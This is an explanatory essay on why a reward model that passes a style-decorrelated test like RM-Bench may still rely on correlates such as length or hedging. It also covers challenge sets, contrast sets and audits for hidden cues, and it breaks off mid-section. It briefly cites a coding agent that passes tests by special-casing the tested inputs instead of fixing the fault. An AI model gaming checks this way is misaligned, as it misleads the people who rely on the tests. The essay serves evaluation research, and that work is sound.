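# Why passing a decorrelated test does not show that a model tracks the intended target

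## What a decorrelated test is and what a pass is taken to show

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a number that estimates how good the response is. Developers train it on pairs of responses in which a person or another model has marked one as better. They use its scores to train a chatbot or to choose the best of several responses. They want the score to depend on the quality of the response, and a decorrelated test is one way to check whether it does.

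Suppose that in the training pairs the better answer is usually also longer and more confident. Real preference data has both patterns to some degree. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) cites counts from open preference datasets in which the longer response is chosen 56 to 63% of the time. Annotators also tend to favor lists. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined a sample of 2,500 training pairs and found that when only one of the two answers had lists, annotators picked it 65.5% of the time. "More confident" here mostly means "less hedged". *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that annotators mark down hedges but do not favor emphatic expressions of certainty, and that reward models also score hedged text lower.

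The *target* is the property that developers want a model's output to depend on, here answer quality. A *correlate* is a property that usually accompanies the target and can stand in for it, as length and confidence do here. A model *tracks* the target if, over the range of cases that matter, its output changes when the target changes and stays the same when only correlates change. A *rival rule* is a rule the model could have learned that uses one or more correlates in place of the target, such as "score the longer answer higher". Many papers call this a shortcut.

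Longer answers often contain more information, so some of the correlation between length and quality is legitimate. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) treats part of the correlation between length and reward as irreducible for this reason. A reward model that tracks quality may therefore give long answers higher scores on average, but it should not raise the score when someone pads an answer without improving it, or rank a long wrong answer above a short correct one.

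### Why ordinary accuracy cannot separate quality from length

The usual check is to hold back some of the labeled pairs and count how often the reward model scores the better answer higher. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the better answer is the longer one in 80 of 100 held-back pairs. A reward model that scores answers on their content, and is 85% accurate regardless of length, gets 68 of those 80 pairs right and 17 of the other 20. A model that relies heavily on length also gets 85 right in total, with all 80 of the pairs where the better answer is longer but only 5 of the 20 where it is shorter.

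Training does not reliably separate them either. The standard loss for one pair is $-\log \sigma(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-))$, where $r$ is the score, $x$ the prompt, $y^+$ the chosen response, $y^-$ the rejected one, and $\sigma$ the logistic function, which turns a score difference into a probability. The loss is small whenever the chosen response scores well above the rejected one, regardless of why it does. A model that scores by length gets a high loss only on the minority of pairs in which the better answer is shorter.

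A *decorrelated test* is a test set built so that a named correlate no longer predicts the target. If the correlate is length and the target is correctness, the tester has to change the length of an answer without changing its correctness. Computing the correlation between length and score doesn't help much, because long answers also tend to have more structure and more content. Bharadwaj and colleagues point out that simple correlation analysis can conflate such features.

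### Building the test: RM-Bench

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) is a test of this kind for reward models, with about 1,330 prompts in chat, code, math and safety. Each step in its design removes one way of getting the right answer for the wrong reason.

RM-Bench starts with a right and a wrong answer to each prompt. Earlier benchmarks often took the better answer from a strong language model and the worse one from a weak model, so a reward model could succeed by recognizing the strong model's style. RM-Bench mostly takes both from GPT-4o. For chat, the researchers prompted GPT-4o to insert factual errors into a correct answer, and human annotators checked both versions. For code and math, the researchers sampled many solutions to each problem and used unit tests or known answers to select one correct and one incorrect solution. For harmful prompts, the refusal comes from GPT-4o,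 but the harmful reply comes from a different model with its safeguards removed.

The researchers then prepared the right and the wrong answer in three styles each. The first was GPT-4o's default output, which is long and uses Markdown, the markup that produces headings, bullet points and bold type. For the second, they had GPT-4o remove the Markdown to get a detailed plain-text version. For the third, they had it summarize the plain-text version to get a concise one.

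Finally they compared every version of the right answer with every version of the wrong one, nine pairings per prompt, and sorted the pairings by which side had the more elaborate style:

| | Wrong answer: concise | Wrong answer: detailed | Wrong answer: detailed, Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Right answer: concise** | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| **Right answer: detailed** | Easy | Normal | Hard |
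| **Right answer: detailed, Markdown** | Easy | Easy | Normal |

The right answer has the more elaborate style in the Easy pairings, the wrong answer has it in the Hard pairings, and the styles match in the Normal pairings. There are three pairings of each kind, so across all nine a more elaborate style does not predict which answer is right. A reward model that scored the more elaborate answer higher would get all of the Easy pairings right, none of the Hard ones and about half of the Normal ones. A reward model that judged content alone should do about equally well on all three kinds.

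Early results looked more like a mixture. The second row below is a content-only scorer invented for comparison, and the last three are reward models from the original evaluation.

| Scorer | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More elaborate style wins (expected) | 100 | about 50 | 0 | about 50 |
| Content only, right three times in four (expected) | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 | 70.1 |
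| BTRM_Qwen2_7b_0613 | 90.7 | 69.7 | 34.5 | 64.9 |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct-v1.0 | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 | 64.8 |

The Skywork model had the best average of the nearly 40 that Liu and colleagues tested, but it still scored below chance when style favored the wrong answer. The averages in the last two rows differ by only a tenth of a point, yet one model loses 56 points between Easy and Hard while the other gains 12, which suggests that the second model penalizes elaborate answers. A *pass* on RM-Bench ought to mean that Easy and Hard accuracy are close together and both well above 50%, which a high average does not establish.

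One reward model's scores for answers to a prompt about Schrödinger's cat show how a single comparison can go wrong. The correct answer, that the thought experiment illustrates quantum superposition, scored 4.48. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" makes the answer false, but it scored 4.47. The false answer scored 4.66 with a further clause added to the end.

The decorrelation is weaker in code than in chat. In chat, the detailed plain-text version of a right answer averages 351 tokens (word fragments, the units in which language models read text), and the concise version averages 40. In code, the averages are 628 and 503, so the "concise" version is only about a fifth shorter, and the length difference the rule relies on is much smaller. Right and wrong answers also match only approximately in length. In chat, the detailed wrong answers are about 16% longer than the detailed right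 ones. These are features of the *construction method*, the procedure that produced a test set, which covers its source texts, editors or generating model, templates, filters and labeling. On RM-Bench, a "concise" answer is in practice GPT-4o's summary of a longer GPT-4o answer.

### Where the method came from

The method is older than reward models of this kind and was developed in natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that models were answering "it follows" whenever the second sentence reused words from the first. That rule fit the training data well, where 2,158 examples supported it and 261 contradicted it. They used templates to generate a *challenge set* called HANS, a test set built to make a known rival rule fail. One example pairs "The doctor was paid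 by the actor" with "The doctor paid the actor", which reuses the first sentence's words but does not follow from it. Four models that did well on the ordinary test scored below 10% on most of the cases where word overlap gives the wrong answer, when guessing would give 50%.

A year later, *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) proposed a method that depends less on suspecting a particular shortcut. Experts take items from an existing test and make small edits that change the right answer. For example, they might turn a negative film review into a positive one while keeping most of its wording. The edited items form a *contrast set*, and a model gets credit for consistency only if it answers every item in the group correctly. Across ten datasets, leading models did worse on the edited items than on the originals. On DROP, a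 reading-comprehension test that requires arithmetic, the score fell from 79.9 to 54.2. Human scores fell much less on the four datasets where the researchers tested themselves, so the edits had not simply made the questions harder.

RM-Bench draws on both traditions. Its Hard pairings, like the examples in HANS, make a known rival rule fail. Its chat answers differ by inserted errors, much as the items in a contrast set differ by edits.

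### Three claims that rest on one pass

Suppose the reward model from the opening example passes RM-Bench, with 85% accuracy on both Easy and Hard. People use results like this to support claims of quite different strength.

The most modest claim is that the model does not rely on the named correlate, which here means that length and Markdown do not sway its scores when they are varied as in RM-Bench. The test addresses this claim directly, but the result may not hold when length is varied in other ways. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) took correct math solutions averaging 171 words and had a language model expand them to 477 without changing the answer. Several of the newer reward models they tested, from families whose developers had curated the training data against length bias, then made more mistakes because they relied on length in the opposite direction,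 giving the padded correct solutions lower scores.

A stronger claim is that the model relies on no correlate at all. Hardly any paper states this explicitly, but broad claims about "style" come close to it. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) evaluates its reward models on seven benchmarks, including RM-Bench, and lists "resistance to stylistic biases" among the models' strengths. *AdaJudge* (2026) likewise describes the RM-Bench protocol as an explicit test of robustness to stylistic bias. Style includes tone, hedging, flattery, jargon and much else, but RM-Bench varies only two features of it. The RM-Bench paper acknowledges this and suggests adding more style features in future work.

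The strongest claim is that the model tracks the target. For this to be true, the model must not rely on correlates, and its scores must also respond to changes in quality, both on the test prompts and on others. The second condition is needed because a scorer that assigned scores at random would rely on no correlate but would track nothing. Wang and colleagues write that a reward model which computes its score from substantive features will do well on all three RM-Bench splits. That is a reasonable prediction, but inferring from good scores that a model uses substantive features requires knowing that no rival rule could produce the same scores.

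Gardner and colleagues acknowledged this limit in their own method, writing that contrast sets "only have negative predictive power." A failure shows that a model has misplaced the boundary between right and wrong answers, but a pass cannot confirm that the model has placed it correctly. They thought the same was true of ordinary tests and challenge sets. This may be slightly too severe, since a pass is some evidence against the particular rule the test was built to detect. How strong that evidence is, and which other rules it counts against, is a matter of probability. But their point still applies to anyone who concludes, without further evidence, that a score follows quality because length does not sway it.

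Two gaps lie between those statements. One is that the test may have left other correlates in place. RM-Bench does not vary confidence. If GPT-4o hedges more in the answers it gets wrong, and the hedges survive the rewriting into other styles, then a rule that penalizes hedging will beat chance on Easy, Normal and Hard, and score equally well on all three. Whether GPT-4o does this is an empirical question, but current reward models do rely on confidence. Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of answers and compared the scores with those of the bare answers. All five reward models in the study tended to score a direct wrong answer above a hedged wrong one, and accuracy fell by 22.6% on average when the correct answer carried the hedge. A modest penalty for hedging a correct answer would be defensible, but not one that ranks it below a wrong answer. Three of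 the five were Skywork-Reward-V2 models, one of which averages 82.6 on RM-Bench. An average is not a pass in the strict sense, but this one is well above anything in the original evaluation.

The other gap concerns the training data. Once a test is public, developers can train on data built in the same way, and the model may then improve on items with that construction and not much elsewhere. When McCoy and colleagues added HANS-like examples to the training data, most of their models went on to do very well on HANS, and the researchers raised the possibility that the models had merely memorized the templates. Gardner and colleagues withheld contrast sets from training for a similar reason: training on them could teach models new simple rules that work only on items of that kind. Reward-model research now does something close to what they avoided. Wang and colleagues use losses on RM-Bench's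 own splits to decide how much weight each training pair should get. A good Hard score after such training does not by itself show whether length has stopped mattering in general or only in GPT-4o's answers and GPT-4o's summaries of them.

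## What one pass rules out and what it leaves open

A pass on a length-decorrelated test is evidence against the rule "score the longer answer higher" because a model that followed this rule would have failed. It is evidence against any other rule only to the extent that a model following that rule would also have failed. A pass on RM-Bench therefore nearly rules out a preference for elaborate style, but it may be no evidence against the hedging rule described earlier, because a model following that rule could do well on both Easy and Hard pairings.

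Bayes' rule makes the inference exact. Let $Q$ be the hypothesis that the model tracks quality and $R$ the hypothesis that it follows some particular rival rule. After a pass, the odds between them are

$$\frac{P(Q\mid \text{pass})}{P(R\mid \text{pass})} = \frac{P(Q)}{P(R)} \times \frac{P(\text{pass}\mid Q)}{P(\text{pass}\mid R)}.$$

A pass changes the odds between a model that tracks quality and one that follows the rival rule only through the ratio of their chances of passing. If the first has a 95% chance and the second has a 5% chance, a pass multiplies the odds in favor of quality by 19. If both have a 95% chance, the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. A test can be very hard for most models and still have a ratio near 1 for the rival rule that matters.

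### What a good score on a contrast set can confirm

Gardner and colleagues warned that contrast sets have only negative predictive power because nobody can label every input near a test item. A contrast set usually contains one to five edits of that item, so a model that passes may still go wrong on inputs that lie between the labeled ones. They therefore describe the score as an upper bound on how well the model's decision boundary matches the correct one near that item. Since one wrong answer fails the whole set, adding edits can turn a pass into a failure but never the reverse.

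Failures can help show what a model relies on. One of the ten models was a dependency parser, a program that works out which words in a sentence modify which. Gardner and colleagues took sentences such as "They demanded talks with local US commanders" and changed the ending, for example to "with great urgency", so that the "with" phrase modifies "demanded" instead of "talks". The parser had scored 95.7% on a standard benchmark, but it got both versions right in only 17.3% of cases. The researchers concluded that it was mostly going by which of "demanded" and "talks" had the stronger affinity with the word "with", and ignoring what came next.

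They interpreted good scores less strictly. A model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative was fully correct on 77.8% of its contrast sets, and a model that judges whether a statement supports or opposes a claim was fully correct on 78.8%. They took these scores to suggest that existing models already capture the phenomena in those two datasets relatively well. That may be true, but the scores are only upper bounds, so they can't establish it. The inference also requires that no simpler rule would have done as well, which is doubtful for film reviews. In one published example, the edit changes "gags are copious" to "gags are hilarious" and "fails miserably to create any meaningful connection" to "creates a deep connection". A rule that counted positive and negative words would probably get both versions right.

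Searching for correlates has the same weakness. A *partial-input baseline* is a classifier that sees only part of each item, too little to determine the right answer. If it predicts the labels anyway, that part contains a correlate of the labels. But when the baseline fails, the dataset may still contain trivial patterns that are visible only in the full input, as *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) showed with synthetic and real datasets.

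### How well a correlate can score

Simple mathematics shows that a crude rule can achieve high accuracy on a decorrelated test. High accuracy therefore does not establish that a model tracks the intended target.

Take a pair of answers. Let $T$ be the difference between them in quality and $C$ the difference in some correlate, such as confidence. Which answer comes first is arbitrary, so both differences average zero. Suppose they are jointly normal with correlation $r$. A rule that uses only the correlate picks the better answer whenever $T$ and $C$ have the same sign, and the probability of this is

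$$P(\text{agree}) = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}.$$

The formula comes from a geometric argument. With both differences rescaled to have variance 1, we can write $C = rT + \sqrt{1-r^2}\,Z$, where $Z$ is a standard normal variable independent of $T$. The point $(T, Z)$ is equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin. $T$ is positive on one half of the plane, and $C$ is positive on another half, rotated from the first by an angle of $\arccos r$. $T$ and $C$ therefore have opposite signs in two wedges of that angle, which together make up a fraction $\arccos(r)/\pi$ of the circle. Subtracting this fraction from 1 gives the formula.

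| Correlation $r$ between correlate and quality | Pairs in which the correlate picks the better answer |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% |
| 0.2 | 56.4% |
| 0.4 | 63.1% |
| 0.6 | 70.5% |
| 0.8 | 79.5% |
| 0.9 | 85.6% |

In the open preference datasets mentioned earlier, annotators chose the longer response 56 to 63% of the time, which corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.2 to 0.4 between length and preference. A single correlate that reaches 0.8 is probably rare, but a model can combine several weaker ones. Suppose length, confidence and technical vocabulary each have a correlation of 0.5 with quality and none with each other. Each alone picks the better answer in 66.7% of pairs, while their sum, which has a correlation of 0.87 with quality, does so in 83.3%.

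Suppose a tester removes the link between length and quality but leaves the other two correlates, confidence and vocabulary, unchanged. A model that adds up those two still scores 75%. It does equally well whether the right answer is longer or shorter, so it passes the test without responding to quality at all.

The formula also shows why the level of the passing score matters. To reach 85%, a correlate or combination of correlates needs a correlation of 0.89 with quality among the test items, whereas 70% needs only 0.59. A pass at 85% therefore rules out many weakly correlated rules that a pass at 70% does not. These figures are only a guide, because real differences are rarely normal (an answer either has a list or it doesn't) and a model that responds partly to quality can reach the same score with a weaker correlate.

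### A worked example with four explanations

Suppose a reward model has just passed a length-decorrelated test, and the tester considers four explanations of what the model's scores mainly depend on: quality, length, confidence, or a correlate nobody has listed. The numbers below are invented. The prior is the probability the tester gave each explanation before the test, and the posterior is the probability afterward.

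| The model mainly relies on | Prior | Chance of passing | Prior × chance | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.2850 | 0.48 |
| Length | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.0175 | 0.03 |
| Confidence | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.2000 | 0.34 |
| An unlisted correlate | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.0900 | 0.15 |

The products add up to 0.5925, and dividing each by that total gives the posterior. A model that tracks quality might still fail through bad luck or mislabeled pairs, so its chance of passing is a little below 1. A model that relies on confidence will usually pass, because the test was not designed to change tone, but shortening an answer may remove some of its hedges, so the chance is 0.80. A model that relies on the unlisted correlate has a 0.90 chance of passing, because the test's designers did not try to remove a correlate they hadn't thought of.

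Length falls from the leading explanation to a 3% possibility, as the test's designers intended, but the odds of quality against confidence rise only from 1.2 to about 1.4. Quality becomes more probable mostly because length drops out. Deleting length and rescaling the other three explanations would raise quality from 0.30 to 0.46, and the full calculation gives 0.48. The same rescaling raises the unlisted correlate from 0.10 to 0.15. After a clear pass, the model is still slightly more likely than not to rely mainly on something other than quality.

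More test items of the same kind would make little difference. They would reduce the effect of luck, bringing the 0.95 closer to 1 and the 0.05 closer to 0, but the 0.80 mostly reflects uncertainty about whether confident wording still accompanies quality in the test answers. If it does in the first thousand pairs, it will also do so in the next thousand from the same procedure. A second test that breaks the link between confidence and quality would help more, and a later section adds one to the example.

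### Evidence that training produces such rivals

This matters because training does not seem to reliably produce the model that tracks the target. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) present evidence of this in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training procedure *underspecified* if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data of the same kind as the training data. Such models may behave very differently on other data.

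The simplest illustration from D'Amour and colleagues is an epidemic forecast. Early on, infections grow exponentially at a rate of $\beta - 1/D$, where $\beta$ is the transmission rate and $D$ is the number of days a person stays infectious. Early case counts determine this difference but not the two separate values. For example, with invented numbers, $\beta = 0.3$ and $D = 10$ give a growth rate of 0.2 per day, and so do $\beta = 0.7$ and $D = 2$. In the standard model, about 30% of the population is infectious at the peak in the first case and about 5% in the second. D'Amour and colleagues found pairs of values that fit the early data identically but predicted peaks orders of magnitude apart. The pair that the fitting procedure returned depended on its starting value of $D$.

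They then looked for the same problem in neural networks, including BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. They trained BERT from scratch five times on the same text, changing only the random seed, which determines arbitrary details such as the initial weights. They then trained each of the five versions 20 separate times to score how similar two sentences are, again changing only the seed. All 100 resulting models did about equally well, and their scores correlated with human ratings at between 0.87 and 0.90.

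The researchers tested whether the models relied on stereotypes about gender and work. They measured how much higher a model scored the similarity between "a woman is walking" and "a doctor is walking" than between "a man is walking" and "a doctor is walking", and repeated this for other professions. They then compared the gap for each profession with the percentage of women who work in it. The correlation was about 0.3 for some models and about 0.7 for others. A model's accuracy on the original task only weakly predicted its reliance on gender, with a rank correlation of 0.21. A model could therefore do the task well without relying strongly on gender, but the training procedure did not ensure this.

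The differences are even larger on HANS, the challenge set for word overlap. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained 100 models on MNLI, a large natural language inference dataset, starting each from the same pretrained copy of BERT. The runs differed only in the initial weights of the final classifier and the order of the training examples. All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on held-out MNLI data, and pairs of models agreed on 93.1% of the answers on average. The researchers then tested whether each model could tell that "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". Accuracy on such examples ranged from 0% to 66%, where guessing would give 50%.

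D'Amour and colleagues repeated the HANS test with their own 100 versions of BERT and found a rank correlation of 0.07 between accuracy on MNLI and accuracy on HANS. They also found rank correlations of about −0.1 to 0.2 between HANS and other stress tests, which used changes such as spelling mistakes and added negations. A model that did well on HANS was thus hardly more likely than the others to do well on these tests, even one that also concerned word overlap. The worked example similarly assumes that a pass on length barely changes the odds for confidence.

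D'Amour and colleagues conclude that a stress-test result applies only to the trained model that was tested, not to its architecture or training method. If a developer retrains a reward model on the same data with a new seed, the earlier pass does not automatically apply to the new model.

Some of the variation between runs can be noise from the particular test set. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) trained two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to recognize paraphrases. For the smaller model, the error rate had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points between runs, but the estimated standard deviation in true performance was only 0.21. For the larger model, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08. Differences of a point or less between runs may therefore reflect little difference in true performance, but noise of this size cannot explain a range from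 0% to 66%.

Later work supports the view that the models had learned different solutions. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a follow-up analysis of the 100 models that McCoy, Min and Linzen trained. Training can be pictured as a search for low ground in a landscape where height represents error. In the analysis, the models that used sentence structure and those that relied on word overlap lay in separate basins of this landscape.

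*Helping or Herding?* (2023) found similar evidence for reward models. It compared 25 that had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary held-out data and found that they diverged on other kinds of data. When two reward models built on different pretraining runs each chose the best of 16 answers, they chose different answers more than half the time. Some of these disagreements may be harmless, since several answers could be equally good, but they still show that accuracy on ordinary held-out data leaves open much of what a reward model will select.

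### The objection that every test has this limit

In the 1950s the philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue". Something is grue if it is green and someone examines it before a certain future date, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. Every emerald examined so far fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. Similarly, a reward model that passes a test might track quality on every prompt in the test and score by length on every other prompt. No finite test can rule out all of the infinitely many hypotheses like this. The objection is that this makes the argument against relying on one pass trivial, because it applies equally to drug trials and the strength of bridges and gives a tester no reason to do anything differently.

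The logical point is correct, but the case against relying on one pass rests instead on how probable the rivals were before the test. The rivals in the worked example are plausible because confidence accompanies quality in real data, it is easy to detect from a few words, and researchers have found reward models that respond to it. A rule that changes on exactly the prompts outside the test normally has none of this support. Nothing in ordinary training would lead a model to single out those prompts, so we should give the rule a prior probability too small to matter.

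One exception is a model trained on data built like the test, which could plausibly have learned to judge quality on items of this kind and length on everything else. Whether a rule resembling "grue" is far-fetched or a realistic worry therefore depends on how the model was trained.

Goodman argued that people rightly prefer terms such as "green", which have a long record of use in successful predictions. That record doesn't predict which rules a neural network will learn easily. "The better answer" seems simpler to a person than a weighted sum of length, tone and vocabulary, but the weighted sum may be much easier for a network to learn. McCoy, Min and Linzen suggest that their models varied so much because a network with few built-in biases was equally likely to reach any of many solutions during training. Priors about rival rules should therefore come from experiments on what networks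 learn rather than from a tester's sense of which rule is simplest.

### The objection that an inseparable correlate does no harm

If the more confident answer were also the better one in every pair a reward model will ever score, a model that scored confidence would rank the answers exactly as one that scored quality would. Users would be no worse off with the confidence model, and developers would gain nothing by finding out which one they had.

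This is right if the correlate and quality always agree, and such a model then counts as tracking quality, since the definition covers only the cases that matter. But that condition is very demanding. By the formula above, even a correlate with a 0.99 correlation with quality ranks the worse answer higher in about 4.5% of pairs, although most of these pairs will be close in quality.

More importantly, "never" is a claim about future use, and passing a test where the two went together cannot support it. D'Amour and colleagues describe a network that diagnosed skin cancer from photographs and relied heavily on ink marks that doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks were useful evidence in those photographs because they recorded a doctor's judgment. But such a network is meant to help make that judgment, so in use it would see lesions that nobody had marked yet.

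Training a chatbot with a reward model can break the link between quality and a correlate such as confident wording. When confident wording accompanies correct answers, it is likely in part because writers hedge less when they know the answer. If the reward model favors confidence, the chatbot can raise its scores by dropping hedges whether or not it knows the answer, and confidence stops being a sign of knowledge. A correlate that was inseparable from quality in the test data could therefore separate from it within one round of training.

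Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026) make a more general argument about AI agents in the position paper *Behavioral Systems Require Behavioral Tests*. They say a metric $M$ does not identify a property $\phi$ if two systems can get the same value of $M$ but differ in $\phi$. In one of their examples, two coding agents both pass every test of a repaired program, but the first writes special code for the tested cases and the second fixes the underlying fault. The two programs will behave differently on other inputs.

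They answer people who care only about outcomes by arguing that knowing how a system gets its results is often the best guide to what results it will get in new conditions. They cite research on walking robots in which a simple controller that ignored its sensors was competitive with learned controllers on the usual benchmarks. When the researchers added noise to the sensors, the learned controllers got much worse and the simple one kept working. The example also shows that a more sophisticated system is not always safer. Relying on confidence may be acceptable if a developer can regularly confirm that it still correlates with quality in actual use, but the evidence would then come from that monitoring and not from the original pass.

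### The objection that open-ended doubt understates what models can do

A critic can always say that a model might have passed by using some other correlate. A critic who says this after every pass, without naming the correlate, cannot be proved wrong and will miss real progress. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (Bowman, 2021) collects examples of underclaiming, a related habit in research on language models.

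For example, in a 2017 experiment, researchers altered the items in a reading-comprehension test in ways that fooled many models but not people. The best model scored 39 and 50 on two versions of the altered test. By 2019 a newer model scored 69 and 77, roughly halving the error rates, but later papers still cited the original result as a fact about current systems. Bowman also sampled ten papers analyzing pretrained models from the 2021 conference of a major language-technology association. None studied a model released after the summer of 2019.

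He also gives the example of test sets that contain only items a particular model got wrong. Any model that makes mistakes will score zero on a test set made from its own errors, so readers can't judge its overall ability from that score.

Bowman thinks underclaiming does practical harm. A company that sees its system working well has little reason to listen to researchers who say it understands nothing, and may then ignore their accurate warnings about bias. Researchers who underestimate current models will also be less prepared for more capable ones. He proposes that anyone reporting a failure state what kind of model failed, whether it is much weaker than the best available, and whether the test was designed to trick it or a similar model.

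The BERT experiments above establish that ordinary training can produce rivals that accuracy does not reveal. They do not show how often current training does so, because BERT is far weaker than current models and McCoy and his co-authors designed HANS to expose a weakness of models trained on data like MNLI. For confidence in reward models, the work by Fein, Lamparth and colleagues described earlier is more relevant, since it tested recent models and found that they scored correct answers lower for a single hedge.

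Bowman's proposal applies to people who report failures. A similar standard for people who doubt a success would require them to name a correlate, explain why it would still accompany the target in the test items, and give some reason to think the model uses it. The last requirement is needed because, as *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) points out, a successful partial-input baseline shows that a cue exists, but not that any model uses it. That paper tests for use by editing an item to move the cue while leaving the error in place, so any change in a model's answer must come from the cue. A critic of RM-Bench who found more hedges in the wrong answers would have shown that a hedge-based rule could pass. To show that a particular reward model follows such a rule, the critic would have to add or remove hedges and see whether the model's scores change.

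Some doubts without a named correlate still deserve weight. Bowman accepts that when impressive scores usually lead to disappointment, it is "rational to treat new encouraging results with extreme skepticism". The worked example includes this kind of doubt as one of its four explanations, an unlisted correlate, and gives it a probability that critics can dispute. That probability began at 0.10 and ended at 0.15. To end at 0.50, it would have to begin at about 0.38, with the other three explanations scaled down in proportion. A critic who wants to start there should be able to point to a record of comparable passes, about 38% of which later turned out to depend on correlates nobody had listed.

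## Looking for correlates the test left in place

After the reward model passed the test in the worked example, most of the remaining doubt was about whether it tracked confidence or a correlate that nobody had listed. A tester can reduce both doubts by auditing the test itself, without running the model again. If right and wrong answers differed only in quality, a model that followed a rival rule could do no better than guess, so the tester looks for other differences between them.

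The auditor lists candidate correlates, measures how well each one predicts which answer is right, and trains partial-input baselines to catch combinations of weak cues. The auditor then runs an automated search for features that nobody listed. After removing or balancing any correlates found, the auditor repeats the checks, because rewriting answers to fix one difference can create another.

### Listing candidates and measuring them

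The 2024 survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* separates correlates that exist in the world from those that data sampling creates. Its running example is a classifier that sorts photographs into land birds and water birds. Water birds appear in front of water more often than land birds do, so the background is a correlate in the world. If a photographer's signature happened to appear only on the photographs of water birds, it would be a correlate created by sampling.

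In a preference test, candidate correlates come from both the world and the way the test was built. In the world, good answers tend to be longer, better organized and more confident. The construction method adds others, such as which model wrote each answer and what instructions it had. The two answers in each of RM-Bench's safety pairs came from different models, so any habit that distinguishes those models' writing is also a candidate.

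The next step is to count how often answers with a given feature are right. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, propose a simple statistical test for this. When right and wrong answers are equally common, it is

$$z = \frac{\hat p - 0.5}{\sqrt{0.25/n}},$$

where $n$ is the number of answers with the feature and $\hat p$ is the share of them that are right. A large $z$ means that chance is unlikely to explain the difference from 50%.

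They applied the test to all 28,000 words in the vocabulary of SNLI, a natural language inference dataset with three labels. With so many words, some will look predictive by luck, so they set a strict threshold of about $z = 5$. In a two-label dataset, a word that occurs 100 times would have to appear with one label about 75% of the time to reach that threshold, while a word that occurs 10,000 times would need only 52.5%.

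Earlier researchers had ranked words by how strongly each one was associated with a label, which highlights striking cases. The new test also flagged common words with weak associations, such as "for" and "to". These words affected trained models' predictions. When Gardner and colleagues gave a model trained on SNLI inputs containing a single word, it assigned the associated label a probability 7.9 to 14.7 percentage points higher for words with a large $z$ than for words with a small one. The test also helps explain why the dependency parser described earlier did so badly, since many of the verb and preposition pairs in its contrast set had strong or nearly significant associations with one answer in the training data.

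Evaluation sets are much smaller than SNLI. If hedges appear in 100 answers, a test for that feature alone at the usual 5% level will detect an association only when about 58% or more of those answers have the same label. A search over thousands of features would need about 75%. Naming plausible correlates in advance therefore makes them easier to detect, but failing to find one in a small test is weak evidence that it is absent.

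### Partial-input baselines

Measuring features one at a time misses weak cues that together predict the label. A partial-input baseline can detect them by training a classifier on only part of the input, since the classifier can combine the cues. The best-known demonstrations date from 2018 and 2019 and involve models far weaker than current ones, but the method has not changed.

The crowd workers who built SNLI read a photo caption, called the premise, and wrote three sentences, called hypotheses: one definitely true, one that might be true and one definitely false. The correct label depends on the premise as well as the hypothesis. In 2018 Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone, and it still labeled about 67% of SNLI correctly, when guessing gives about a third. On MNLI it reached about 53%. Workers had habits when writing false sentences, such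 as adding "not" or describing someone as sleeping. In the same year Poliak and colleagues tried hypothesis-only classifiers on ten datasets, and on several of them the classifiers did better than always choosing the most common label.

Niven and Kao went further in 2019 by rebuilding a test of argument comprehension after finding its correlates. Each item gave a claim, a reason for it and two possible warrants (unstated assumptions that would connect the reason to the claim). In one item, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The right warrant is that other search engines don't redirect to Google, and the wrong one is that they all do.

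BERT's best score was 77%, only three points below the average for people without training in the task. But a version of BERT given only the two warrants, without the claim or the reason, reached about 71%. Words such as "not" appeared more often in the right warrants. Niven and Kao then made a mirror image of each item by negating the claim and swapping which warrant was right. In the mirrored item, the claim is that Google *is* a harmful monopoly, and the right warrant is that other search engines all redirect to it. With both versions in the test, every warrant was right once and wrong once, so a rule based only on the warrants could not beat 50%, and BERT's accuracy fell to chance.

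No rule based on warrants alone can work on the rebuilt test, but some simple rules that use the whole item still could. In the Google example, one such rule is to pick the negated warrant when the claim is negated and the other warrant when it isn't. This rule gets both versions right without using any knowledge of monopolies, and a classifier that sees only the claim or only the warrants could not learn it.

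*Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* reported the same problem in SNLI. Researchers had called some SNLI examples "hard" because hypothesis-only classifiers got them wrong, but such a classifier solved 15% of them when it was also given simple patterns from the premise.

### Style-only classifiers on Personalized RewardBench

For a reward model, the partial input can be the response without the prompt, or only the response's stylistic features. Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized RewardBench*, used stylistic features to check a benchmark of 2,830 pairs. The target is how well a response suits a particular user. Each question comes with a list of points that its author wanted covered. Gemini-3-Flash wrote both responses, with instructions to cover those points in the chosen one and avoid them in the rejected one.

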